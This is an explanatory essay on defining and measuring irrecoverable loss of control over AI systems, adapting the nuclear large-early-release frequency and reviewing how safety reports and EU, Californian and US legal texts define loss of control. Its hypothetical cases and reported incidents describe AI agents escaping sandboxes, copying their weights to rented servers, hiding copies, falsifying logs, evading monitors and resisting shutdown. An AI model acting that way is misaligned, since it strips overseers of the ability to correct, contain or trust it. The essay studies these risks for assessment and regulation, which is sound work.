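# Irrecoverable Loss of Control over an AI System as a Risk Measure

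## The nuclear measure and its proposed counterpart for AI

Irrecoverable loss of control over an AI system is a state in which no action available to humans would restore their ability to halt, retrain or contain the system within a stated period. The corresponding risk measure is the expected number of such losses per year. It is modelled on the large early release frequency (LERF), which nuclear regulators use as one of their measures for judging reactors. LERF is the expected number of large releases of radioactivity per reactor per year that occur before protective action can prevent early deaths. A release of the same size does not count if it occurs after the people near the plant have left.

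No regulator or AI developer appears to use a measure of this kind for AI, so anyone who wants one has to build it by analogy with the nuclear measure. Judging the analogy requires knowing what the nuclear measure covers, where it comes from and how far nuclear regulators rely on it.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

In the first decades of nuclear regulation, regulators picked certain hypothetical accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and checked that the plant could withstand them. They did not use accident frequencies. The Reactor Safety Study of October 1975 introduced the first method for quantifying the safety of light-water reactors, the common type cooled by ordinary water. Hossein Nourbakhsh describes this history in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, published in August 2025 by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission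 (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

The method is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks accidents into sequences of events and estimates how often each sequence occurs. A sequence begins with an initiating event that disturbs the plant, such as a pipe break or a storm that cuts the plant off from the electricity grid. The analyst then draws an event tree, which branches on whether each safety system or crew action succeeds, such as whether the backup generators start or the operators restore cooling in time. Every path through the tree finishes at an end state, the condition at which the analyst stops modelling the sequence and counts it. Most paths finish with a safe, cold reactor.

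The frequency of an accident sequence is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probability at each fork that follows. In an invented example, a plant loses grid power once in 50 years, the backup generators then fail one time in 100, and the crew then fails to restore cooling one time in 10. The sequence has a frequency of 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 2 in 100,000 a year. Each probability has to be conditional on what has already happened. If a single flood can both cut the grid connection and disable the generators, multiplying their separate failure rates gives an answer that is far too low.

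Nuclear analysts extend the tree to one of three levels. A Level 1 analysis ends at damage to the reactor core. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that end there gives the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the fuel. A Level 2 analysis estimates how much radioactive material then escapes from the containment, the strong, sealed building around the reactor, and when. A Level 3 analysis uses the local weather, population and evacuation plans to estimate the health effects of that release, both early deaths from very high doses and cancers that appear years later. Levels 2 and 3 each start from the previous level's results and add further uncertainties.

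LERF belongs to Level 2. It is a sum over accident sequences:

LERF = Σᵢ (core damage frequency of sequence i) × (probability of a large early release, given sequence i)

If the loss of power above damages the core at a rate of 2 in 100,000 a year, and the containment then fails early one time in 20, that sequence contributes 1 in a million a year to LERF. A small leak that damages the core 3 times in 100,000 years, but breaches the containment early in only one case in 100, would add 0.3 in a million. A break in a pipe that runs out through the containment wall might damage the core only once in a million years, but the radioactivity would already have a way out, so the conditional probability is 1 and the break would add the full 1 in a million. The total LERF would be 2.3 in a million a year. The broken pipe would supply more than 40% of that total but only about 2% of the core damage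 frequency, so an engineer who looked only at core damage would have ignored it.

### Why a release frequency can stand in for deaths

CDF and LERF are surrogate measures. Each is the frequency of an intermediate event, used in place of a risk of death that is harder to estimate. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the NRC's guide for plant owners who want to change the terms of their licences, uses CDF as the surrogate for an individual's risk of dying later from cancer and LERF as the surrogate for the risk of early death.

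The surrogates stand in for two health objectives that the Commission adopted in 1986. The objective for early deaths is that people living within a mile of the site boundary should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death that Americans generally face from all other accidents. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) shows in full how to get from this objective to a release frequency. It was written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that favours the deployment of advanced reactors.

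NRC has used a background risk of fatal accidents of 5 in 10,000 a year. The figure goes back to data from the 1970s, when motor vehicles accounted for about half of it. One-thousandth of that is 5 in 10 million a year, the most that a reactor should add to a neighbour's risk of early death. The neighbour's actual risk is a sum over releases, in which each release contributes its frequency times the probability that it kills a given person nearby. To turn the sum into a single guideline, NRC staff assumed that one worst case dominates: the containment fails early and widely, and the release reaches people before they can leave. A Level 3 analysis of the Surry plant in Virginia put the probability of early death in such a case at about 0.03. Hence:

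maximum LERF = 0.0000005 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 0.0000167 a year

The staff rounded this down to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. On these assumptions, a plant exactly at the guideline would add 3 in 10 million to a neighbour's yearly risk, which is within the objective.

The guideline for core damage was derived in a similar way. A background cancer death rate of 2 in 1,000 a year gives an objective of 2 in a million. Dividing by 0.004, the highest conditional probability of a later cancer death in the Surry results, gives 5 in 10,000, which the staff rounded down to 1 in 10,000. They assumed that the containment fails outright, so the figure takes no credit for any protection it might provide.

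Both values appear in Revision 3 of the guide, dated January 2018, and NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list of its guides updated in February 2026, shows no later revision. NRC calls the numbers indicative and describes the lines between acceptable and unacceptable regions as intentionally blurry. A plant owner who proposes a change calculates how much it would raise LERF. The staff will consider an increase below 1 in 10 million a year whether or not the owner has calculated the plant's total. They will consider a larger increase, up to 1 in a million a year, only if the owner can reasonably show that the total stays under 1 in 100,000 a year. They would not normally consider an increase above 1 in a million.

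White criticizes the derivation mainly because it depends on a single sequence at a single plant. The worst case that supplied the 0.03 accounts for only 8% of the early-death risk at Surry, while the largest contributor accounts for 24%. Dividing the risk from the sequences in White's table by their combined frequency gives a conditional probability of death closer to 0.01 than to 0.03, which would put the guideline at about 5 in 100,000. The background risk also rose from 5 to 6.8 in 10,000 between 2016 and 2022, largely because of drug overdoses, and an analyst has to decide whether those deaths are accidents to which people are "generally exposed". The guideline is therefore cautious by a factor of a few, and a different plant would yield a different number. But because the number is derived, someone who doubts it can identify the step they doubt and recalculate.

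### How the regulator settled on "early"

The NRC took about a decade to reach this measure, and most of the difficulty was in defining "large". The 1986 policy statement proposed a guideline, for the staff to examine, that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define a large release exactly. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that reviews the agency's safety work, wanted the guideline to rank below the health objectives and above core damage, and to serve as a simpler substitute for the health objectives.

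In 1989 the staff proposed defining a large release as "a release that has a potential for causing an offsite early fatality". Under this definition, the same release could count as large at one site but not at another, depending on who lived nearby. In 1990 the Commission asked for a definition that did not depend on the site. The staff's next version set the threshold as an amount of radioactivity but did not specify the amount. They planned to set it by calculating how much would kill at least one person at a representative site.

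They gave up after calculating that, whatever release amount they chose, a limit of one in a million made the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. This is probably because a release barely able to kill one person would count in full toward the limit but add very little to the average neighbour's risk. In a letter of April 1993, the advisory committee described a more basic problem. A definition of a large release would either replace the existing safety goals or, if made consistent with them, be redundant. In June 1993 the Commission approved ending the work. The agency fell back on two simpler objectives: core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and no more than a one-in-ten chance that the containment fails once the core is damaged. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 100,000, the figure the staff later derived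 for LERF from the health objective.

LERF came from industry. By 1995 most American plants had carried out some kind of PRA in response to a 1988 NRC request that owners look for vulnerabilities to severe accidents, and the owners wanted to use the results. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, coined the term in a guide it issued in August 1995. According to NRC, the institute's definition counted a release if the containment failed no later than four hours after molten fuel broke through the reactor vessel, the opening was wide enough to let out the containment's whole contents within an hour, and nothing scrubbed the escaping gas. It also counted core damage with an unscrubbed path around the containment. The definition did not mention deaths or quantities of radioactivity, and an analyst could determine whether a release met it from a Level 2 model.

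In 1997, NRC staff defined a large early release more loosely, as "a significant unmitigated release from containment before effective evacuation of the close-in population", with a potential for prompt health effects. The definition no longer set a time limit in hours; it depended on whether the release came before effective evacuation. When the Commission approved the draft guide for publication, it switched operating reactors to CDF and LERF as surrogates for its health objectives, but it never wrote them into the policy itself. In 2001 it declined to issue a revised statement, and the 1986 text still stands.

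Years of work on how much radioactivity counts as a "large" release produced no usable definition. The definition that lasted, and that finally made these releases countable, depends on whether the release happens too fast for the emergency response. "Loss of control" over an AI system is at least as vague as "large release", and it could likewise be defined by whether humans can still respond.

The nuclear history is also a reason not to carry the numbers over to AI. The surrogates depend on how a large light-water reactor behaves in an accident, and they do not transfer automatically even to other reactors. When NRC staff drafted a new licensing rule for advanced designs, the commissioners rejected the plan to make the health objectives themselves a licensing requirement. One commissioner, according to White, proposed that each applicant define and justify its own risk metric, with CDF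 and LERF among the options. In August 2026 the NRC released for comment *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide to developing such metrics.

### The mapping to AI

The AI counterpart keeps the three levels and changes what sits at each.

| Level of analysis | End state for a reactor | End state for an AI system |
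|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core damage | Misaligned deployment |
| 2 | Large early release | Irrecoverable loss of control |
| 3 | Early deaths and later cancers | Mass harm |

No published source appears to propose this mapping. It comes from comparing the nuclear definitions with terms used in AI safety, and it has had none of the testing that the nuclear measures went through.

Misaligned deployment means putting a model into use, inside or outside the developer, when its aims conflict with the developer's. It corresponds to core damage because in both cases the hazard exists but the public may still come to no harm. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stopped at roughly this point, with much of the core melted but the containment intact. The AI equivalent would be a developer discovering that a model in service is misaligned and withdrawing it. Correctability, the ability of humans to halt,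 retrain or contain a system in practice, separates that outcome from the next row of the table. The sequence reaches the second end state when humans have lost this ability and nothing they could do would restore it within the stated period.

The formula carries over in the same shape:

frequency of irrecoverable loss = Σⱼ (frequency of misaligned deployment by route j) × (probability that humans lose correctability for good, given route j)

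A route here is a way the deployment comes about and unfolds. In one, the model misbehaves openly on its first day and the staff withdraw it. In another, it behaves well for months while it gains access to the systems its developers would use to stop it. The second might be much rarer and still dominate the total, as the broken pipe did in the reactor example. Splitting the frequency this way also separates two kinds of safety work. Better training and testing lower the first factor, while better monitoring and rehearsed shutdowns lower the second.

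"Early" does not apply to AI in quite the same way as it does in LERF. In LERF, it means before people nearby have evacuated, and evacuation does nothing to the reactor. People cannot evacuate from an AI system that operates wherever there are computers, so the response that must happen in time is correcting the system itself. How much time to allow for that correction, and when to start counting, are disputed.

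A larger gap is that AI has no basis for deriving a guideline. LERF became a surrogate because NRC had a health objective of 5 in 10 million and an estimate of 0.03 for the chance of death given a release. AI has no agreed objective for mass harm, and researchers disagree widely about the probability that mass harm would follow a permanent loss of control. Without both numbers, the mapping can help organise an estimate but cannot provide a tolerable frequency. The advisory committee's 1993 objection also applies here. Treating permanent loss of control as a catastrophe in its own right means proposing a new safety goal, which should be defended as one, while treating it as a stand-in for deaths requires an estimate of how likely deaths are once control is lost.

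Three differences between reactors and AI systems put further strain on the comparison.

A containment building has a known strength. In 1993 the Commission approved a goal that, in the more likely severe accidents, the containment of a new design should stay leak-tight for about 24 hours after core damage begins, with the stresses on it kept within the limits of a published engineering code. The isolated computing environments and access controls meant to hold a model have no comparable rating. During some shutdown work the containment is open, and NRC accepts that the LERF guideline is then impractical, so owners may instead meet a stricter limit on core damage, such as 1 in 100,000. An equivalent rule for AI would set the conditional probability to 1 and treat every misaligned deployment as a loss of control. This is cautious, but it gives a developer no credit for being able to shut a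 system down, which removes the reason for having a second level.

An AI system may also react to the response, unlike molten fuel, which follows heat and gravity whatever the operators intend. If the system's aims conflict with its developers', it might behave differently once it detects an attempt to halt it, and the probability at that fork would then depend on what the system anticipates. A shutdown drill that works on a compliant model is therefore weak evidence that shutdown would work on one that resists. The forks also stop being independent, because a system that evades its monitors may use the same means to defeat the shutdown procedure. Nuclear analysts have met a milder form of this problem in sabotage. In 1980, the advisory committee listed sabotage and earthquakes among the reasons nobody could show with great confidence that fuel melts much less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years.

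Nuclear regulators have never had enough large releases to estimate their frequency directly, and the 1986 policy statement acknowledged a "direct lack of severe accident experience". But they know from long experience roughly how often generators fail to start and valves stick, and they use PRA to estimate the frequency of a rare accident from these common failures. For AI, there is no irrecoverable loss of control on record and no comparable data on how often monitors miss a misaligned model or a shutdown procedure fails. Even in the nuclear case, PRA leaves out some causes. NRC gives the influence of organisational performance on plant risk as an example of something analysts cannot yet assess explicitly. Analysts of AI risk would face the same kind of problem in almost every accident sequence, because they would have to estimate whether the people in charge of a valuable system would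 halt it on ambiguous evidence.

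## The view that control is lost when no way back remains

Some researchers define "loss of control" as irrecoverable. On their view, people have not lost control of a system if they can still regain it, however badly the system behaves in the meantime.

The wording comes from two international reports. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, described loss of control as AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a conference in Singapore, used almost the same words and gave artificial general intelligence as an example of such a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues,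 2026) kept the phrase, dropped the example, and added that people may cede control passively or an AI system may actively undermine it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has since changed the wording in its main text to describe regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible", but its glossary still uses "no clear path". "Impossible" is stricter than "no clear path" because it excludes cases where a doubtful path remains, while "extremely costly" is looser because it includes losses that people know how to undo, but only with great sacrifice. Only "impossible" expresses the view that control is lost when no way back remains.

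Counting only irreversible losses of control excludes minor failures. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, gives the example of a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails, which is technically a loss of control. The paper treats loss of control as a matter of degree, but traces the yes-or-no version to the founding literature of AI safety, in which a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not.

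### A severity scale with a point of no return

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, includes a similar threshold in a graded scale. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven warning indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and sets five severity levels above a baseline.

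| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Several research findings agree on one indicator, or isolated incidents occur in production |
| 3, high | Repeated production incidents show a consistent pattern, or two indicators occur together |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
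| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms, including containment, fundamentally compromised; corrective measures ineffective; harm at scale |

A note to the scale marks a threshold above which systems "cannot be restored to safe states without destructive measures". In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the three authors, says the difference between levels 3 and 4 is whether the situation can, in theory, be reversed. It can at level 3, but she says more cautiously that at level 4 the ability to change course "may start to break down".

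The criteria for level 4 do not test reversibility directly. A system could show three indicators and do measurable harm while its owner could still unplug it. Because of the exception for destructive measures, level 4 also includes recoverable cases in which people can stop a system by wrecking the data centre it runs in. Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work, is closer to irrecoverable loss. The scale works better as a warning device, which is its intended use, and its authors take no position on which level applies today.

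### Why a yes-or-no end state suits risk assessment

A model that evades its monitoring might be caught and then evade it again, so an analyst could keep adding branches to the event tree indefinitely. The analyst can stop at irrecoverable loss, because no later branch leads back to control. Mathematicians call a state that a process can never leave an absorbing state. *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (De Lara, 2018) includes one, called the "cemetery point", in its model of how cities and fisheries recover from shocks.

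An absorbing state also makes events easy to count, because a system can enter it only once. With recoverable losses, the analyst has to decide whether three escapes by the same agent in one week count as one event or three, and how a ten-minute lapse compares with a ten-month one. A graded scale can record all of these, but someone has to choose weights to combine them into a yearly frequency.

The main argument for the view is that a permanent loss removes every later chance to learn from a mistake and correct it. If a system has a flaw in its aims and people have a 50% chance each year of finding and fixing it, the flaw lasts two years on average. At 10% the average is ten years, and at zero the flaw lasts as long as the system does.

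*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) limits its review to systems that seek power, because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that losing control permanently will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, but that the outcome will be locked in indefinitely. This is a reason to count permanent losses of control separately from the deaths that may follow.

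The argument is strongest when the chance of correction is exactly zero. But if the chance were one in a thousand each year, a flaw would last a thousand years on average, which is also permanent for practical purposes. The definition therefore needs a threshold above zero.

### Turning the phrase into a definition

None of the reports gives such a threshold, but a standard problem in control engineering has a suitable form. *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (2012) concerns systems that move partly at random and partly under someone's control. Given a starting state, a time limit T and a probability p, the problem is to determine whether any policy can, with probability at least p, steer the system into a target set within T without first entering a forbidden set. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026)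 expresses the answer through a function V, the highest probability of success any policy can achieve.

If the target is the set of situations in which humans can halt, retrain or contain an AI system, the phrase "no clear path" becomes:

V(x, T) = the highest probability, over all responses open to humans, of restoring correctability within time T, starting from situation x

The loss is irrecoverable if V(x, T) < p, meaning that the best available response has less than probability p of restoring correctability within time T. This version combines the two literatures, and no published definition of loss of control appears to use it. Each part of this version involves a choice.

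The first question is whose responses count. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues refer to what "the human operator" can do, whereas the safety report refers to "anyone". If a model has copied itself onto rented servers, its developer may be unable to stop it, but the company that owns the servers could still shut them down, or a government could order it to. Since the end state is meant to be final, the analyst should include everyone who could act.

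The next choice is which actions responders can take. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electricity. Responders can try to cut off any of these, but their chance of success depends on preparation. He argues that physical shutdown switches under human control, or machines that act only on cryptographic authorisation, could make some otherwise impossible recoveries possible, though extremely costly. Whether there is "no path" to recovery therefore depends on both the AI system and how prepared society is at the time. A government could make irrecoverable loss less frequent by improving that preparation, without changing any model.

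Some actions would stop the system but do as much damage as the system itself. Gruetzemacher's most severe class of response includes shutting down power and production, and permits catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome. If an analyst allows such measures, few losses count as irrecoverable. The analyst can rule them out by listing the outcomes that responders may not cause during recovery in the engineering problem's forbidden set.

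The same mathematics helps separate "extremely costly" from "impossible" in the safety report's new wording. The first term describes the situation in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) where a controller can reach the target with probability p and looks for the lowest-cost way to do so. The second describes the situation where the controller cannot reach the target with that probability and concentrates on raising it.

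Control has to last to count as restored. The 2012 paper distinguishes between reaching the target at some point before T and being there at T, and for AI the second is the safer requirement. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices, and that responders would have to start over if they lifted containment too soon. De Lara likewise requires a recovered system to remain normal afterwards.

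The probability threshold p and the time limit T still have to be chosen. If p is 0, control never counts as lost, because no probability is below zero, and if p is 100%, control counts as lost whenever recovery is in any doubt. "Impossible", taken literally, puts p just above zero, while "no clear path" suggests something higher, perhaps 10% or 50%. T has no natural value either. For a reactor, it depends on how long evacuation takes. For an AI system, it should reflect how long people could tolerate the system running uncorrected. Raising T makes recovery more likely, so fewer cases count as losses, while raising p makes more cases count.

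### Two invented cases

Suppose a customer-service agent restarts itself whenever staff stop it, but runs only in its owner's data centre and has no copies elsewhere. The best response has a 30% chance of working within ten minutes and a 90% chance within an hour, and cutting the power raises the chance to 99.9% within a day. With T set at one day, the agent is recoverable whether p is 10%, 50% or 99%. It counts as lost if the analyst allows much less time but still requires a good chance of success, as with T at one hour and p at 99%, or T at ten minutes and p at 50%. Such settings might make sense for software that controls a power grid, but not for an agent that answers customers' emails.

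The borderline case is a model that has copied its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, to rented servers in a dozen countries and pays for them with money it earns. Police and cloud companies keep seizing servers. In one version, they have a steady 5% chance each month of removing every copy for good, so their chance of success within n months is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. In the other, the model gets better at hiding, and that chance falls by a fifth each month, from 5% to 4% to 3.2% and so on.

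| Time allowed (T) | Steady chance: success within T | Verdict at p = 10% / 50% | Falling chance: success within T | Verdict at p = 10% / 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | Lost / lost | 5% | Lost / lost |
| 1 year | 46% | Recoverable / lost | 21% | Recoverable / lost |
| 2 years | 71% | Recoverable / recoverable | 22% | Recoverable / lost |
| 5 years | 95% | Recoverable / recoverable | 22% | Recoverable / lost |

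In the steady version, the verdict changes from lost to not lost in the third month if p is 10%, and in the fourteenth if p is 50%. Responders who keep trying will almost certainly succeed eventually, so the loss may be long but isn't permanent. In the falling version, their total chance of success levels off at about 22%, so with p at 25% the model is lost for every value of T. This levelling-off is the closest match to "no way back", because more time no longer helps. An analyst can detect it only by calculating the verdict for several values of T.

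The choice also changes the risk measure. If an escape like the steady one happened once in ten years, it would add 0.1 a year to the frequency of irrecoverable loss at p = 50% and T = one year, but nothing at p = 10%. Readers therefore can't interpret a published frequency unless p and T are given with it.

### Two objections

One objection is that people can confirm an irrecoverable loss only afterwards, and perhaps not even then. If responders fail for the whole of T, they learn that the responses they tried did not work, but this does not prove that the best response had a chance of success below p. If they succeed, they may have been lucky. Uuk and colleagues add that the most severe incidents may not be detectable or attributable, so some losses might never be recorded.

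This is a good reason not to use the definition as an alarm. It is a weaker objection to using the definition in a PRA, where analysts count end states in a model, as they do for large radioactive releases from reactors. For AI, analysts could measure how often a search misses a copy or a shutdown drill fails. They still could not check the total against experience, and Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2026 Singapore Consensus that assessing loss of control is "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

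Judging recovery impossible could even do harm during an incident. Gruetzemacher reasons that no response plan is needed for scenarios where recovery is impossible. If officials wrongly placed the steady version of the escape in that category and called off the search, they would give up a 46% chance of success within a year.

The other objection is to the word "clear", because a path may exist that nobody has noticed. For example, every hidden copy might pay for its servers through one bank account, which the bank could freeze. "No clear path" would then describe what the responders know, and it would stop being true as soon as someone spotted the account, even though the model had not changed.

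De Lara's framework addresses part of this problem. It allows only strategies that use the information a decision-maker has at the time, which may be partial or mistaken. Under that rule, responders cannot freeze an account they don't know about, but they can search for a weak point. What they don't know is part of their situation, just as the number of copies is, so V should include the chance that they find the account within T.

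The analyst's own ignorance should be treated separately from the chance of recovery. Suppose the analyst cannot tell whether an escaped model has hidden copies. Responders have a 60% chance of recovery within a year if it has none, and a 2% chance if it has some. If both cases are equally likely, the average is 31%, well above a p of 10%, so an analyst who used the average would record no loss. But if hidden copies exist, the chance of recovery is below p and the model is lost. The analyst should give each case its own branch in the event tree and count half a loss.

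Neither step helps much when nobody has tried anything like the response in question. Experts might then put its chance of success anywhere from 1% to 60%, and the verdict would depend on whose estimate the analyst used. The engineering problem also assumes random disturbances, and that assumption would not hold for an AI system that adapts to each response.

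## The view that control is lost when oversight becomes unreliable

Lawmakers and regulators have mostly judged loss of control by whether human oversight worked when it was supposed to, not by whether people can regain control. Under the texts they have written, a loss of control over an AI system still counts if people regain control two days later.

### What the legal texts count

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the clearest definition. It names loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, and describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" sets a demanding standard. If an off switch works nine times in ten, people can still regain control, but few would call the switch reliable. The definition doesn't require the loss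 to be permanent, and the code's general account of systemic risks lists being difficult or impossible to reverse as a contributing characteristic, not an essential one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act.

Developers who sign the code do not have to report every loss of reliable control. The reporting deadline depends on what the model's behaviour led to: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The cybersecurity category explicitly includes a model taking its own weights out of secure storage, even if nobody comes to harm. The code defines a "near miss" as a case in which a serious incident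 could have happened but didn't. Developers must consider near misses in their own risk assessments, but they have to report them only as background in a report on a serious incident.

California's SB 53 is binding law and took effect on January 1, 2026. The enacted text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

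- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm, where the risk is of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

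Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it excludes tests designed to elicit deception. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, legislators added the condition about death or injury to the loss-of-control clause by amendment.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a California emergency official told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. But that exclusion appears only in the deception clause. A better explanation for the other three clauses is that the incident didn't cause injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI has since asked California to expand the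 law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information.

The broadest definition is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system acts against its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without permission, exceeds its intended scope, pursues goals nobody intended, subverts oversight or shutdown, or otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is "harmful to humanity". Only the last of these mentions harm, and none has to be permanent. An attempt at any of them would also count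 as an "adverse AI incident".

The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and collect data on how likely such incidents are for each one, but it would not require companies to report incidents. These data would come closer to a frequency than anything in the European or Californian text. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, shows no action after the Senate referred the bill to committee. A House bill drafted in July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act*, also proposes federal oversight of frontier AI, but as of September the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law.

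TC260, a Chinese standards committee, released AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as guidance on September 15, 2025, updating its 2024 framework. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see in the framework a growing concern about losing control of AI. Risk grades can guide precautions, but they are not enough to determine whether a particular event was a loss of control.

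The American and European texts differ most on harm:

| Provision | Whose ability? | Ability to do what? | Is harm necessary? | Is permanence necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, risk to assess | Humans | Reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | No |
| EU code, incident to report | Not specified | Not specified; the test is the outcome | Usually, but a serious security breach is enough | Only for infrastructure disruption |
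| SB 53, loss of control | Not specified | "Control", undefined | Yes, death or bodily injury | No |
| SB 53, deception | The developer | Control and monitor the model | No, but catastrophic risk must rise | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Designers or operators | Keep the system within its instructions, rules and purpose, and oversee it or shut it down | Only in the catch-all | No |

### One escape under each definition

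Suppose a company is testing a coding agent in an isolated environment. The agent finds a password in an old file, reaches the internet and spends two days renting servers on the company's account to finish its task faster. An engineer notices the bill and shuts the agent down at the first attempt. No weights have left the company and nobody is hurt.

This is far from an irrecoverable loss, but whether it fits the European description of the risk is harder to decide. Nobody was directing the agent for two days, though the staff could have stopped it at any moment if they had known. They never lost control if an ability counts as intact until it fails in use, but they lost it for two days if the test is whether oversight worked in practice. The word "reliably" in the description favours the second reading.

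Small changes to the story alter who has to report it. In every version below, the staff still stop the agent after two days and remove any copies.

| What else the agent does | EU code: report due? | SB 53: report due? | Hawley–Blumenthal bill: loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Falsifies its logs to deceive the developer | Probably not | Possibly, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |
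| Breaks into another company's servers | Yes, within 5 days, if the breach is serious | No | Yes |
| Copies its weights to a rented server | Yes, within 5 days | No | Yes |
| Disrupts a clinic's software, seriously injuring a patient | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 15 days | Yes |

Suppose that one year brings 200 plain escapes, 20 escapes with falsified logs, five serious break-ins, two incidents of copied weights and one that injures a patient. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, all 228 count as losses of control. The European code would produce eight reports, and SB 53 between one and 21, depending on how the state treats the falsified logs. Only the injury would appear in both the European and Californian reports. A published rate of "loss of control incidents" would therefore mean little without the legal definition used.

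### Why count losses that people can reverse?

These events are much easier to establish than an irrecoverable loss. Network records can show that an agent connected to a server it had no permission to use, though someone still has to check them. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to OpenAI's own tests. SB 53 partly allows for this by letting members of the public, as well as developers, report incidents.

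A legal duty to report also makes more sense for an event that people can still act on. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argues that governments need to hear of critical incidents in time to intervene before they become catastrophes. A company could also report a permanent loss, but the report could not help anyone regain control of that system. California's 15-day deadline is poorly suited to fast incidents, since the two-day escape would be over long before the report was due. However, SB 53 sets a 24-hour deadline for critical incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

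Even a late report is useful as evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes a dilemma for policymakers, in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy, and it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

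The statistical case for counting mild events is strong. If permanent losses occur independently at a constant rate, ten years without one show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3 a year. Showing by observation alone that the rate is below one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a loss. But 50 mild incidents in a single year would be enough to estimate their rate to within roughly 30%, so regulators could see whether it was rising or whether a new safeguard had reduced it.

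### Trivial events, grave events and precursors

One objection is that a count of mild events mixes trivial events with serious ones. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, an agent that uses American spelling after its operator has asked for British has acted contrary to its instructions. If a regulator counts that alongside a model copying its own weights, the total is a poor measure of danger. The total can also change when the danger hasn't. A company that doubles its monitoring may report twice as many incidents without becoming less safe, and a company that fixes the spelling problem may halve its count without closing the route out of its test environment.

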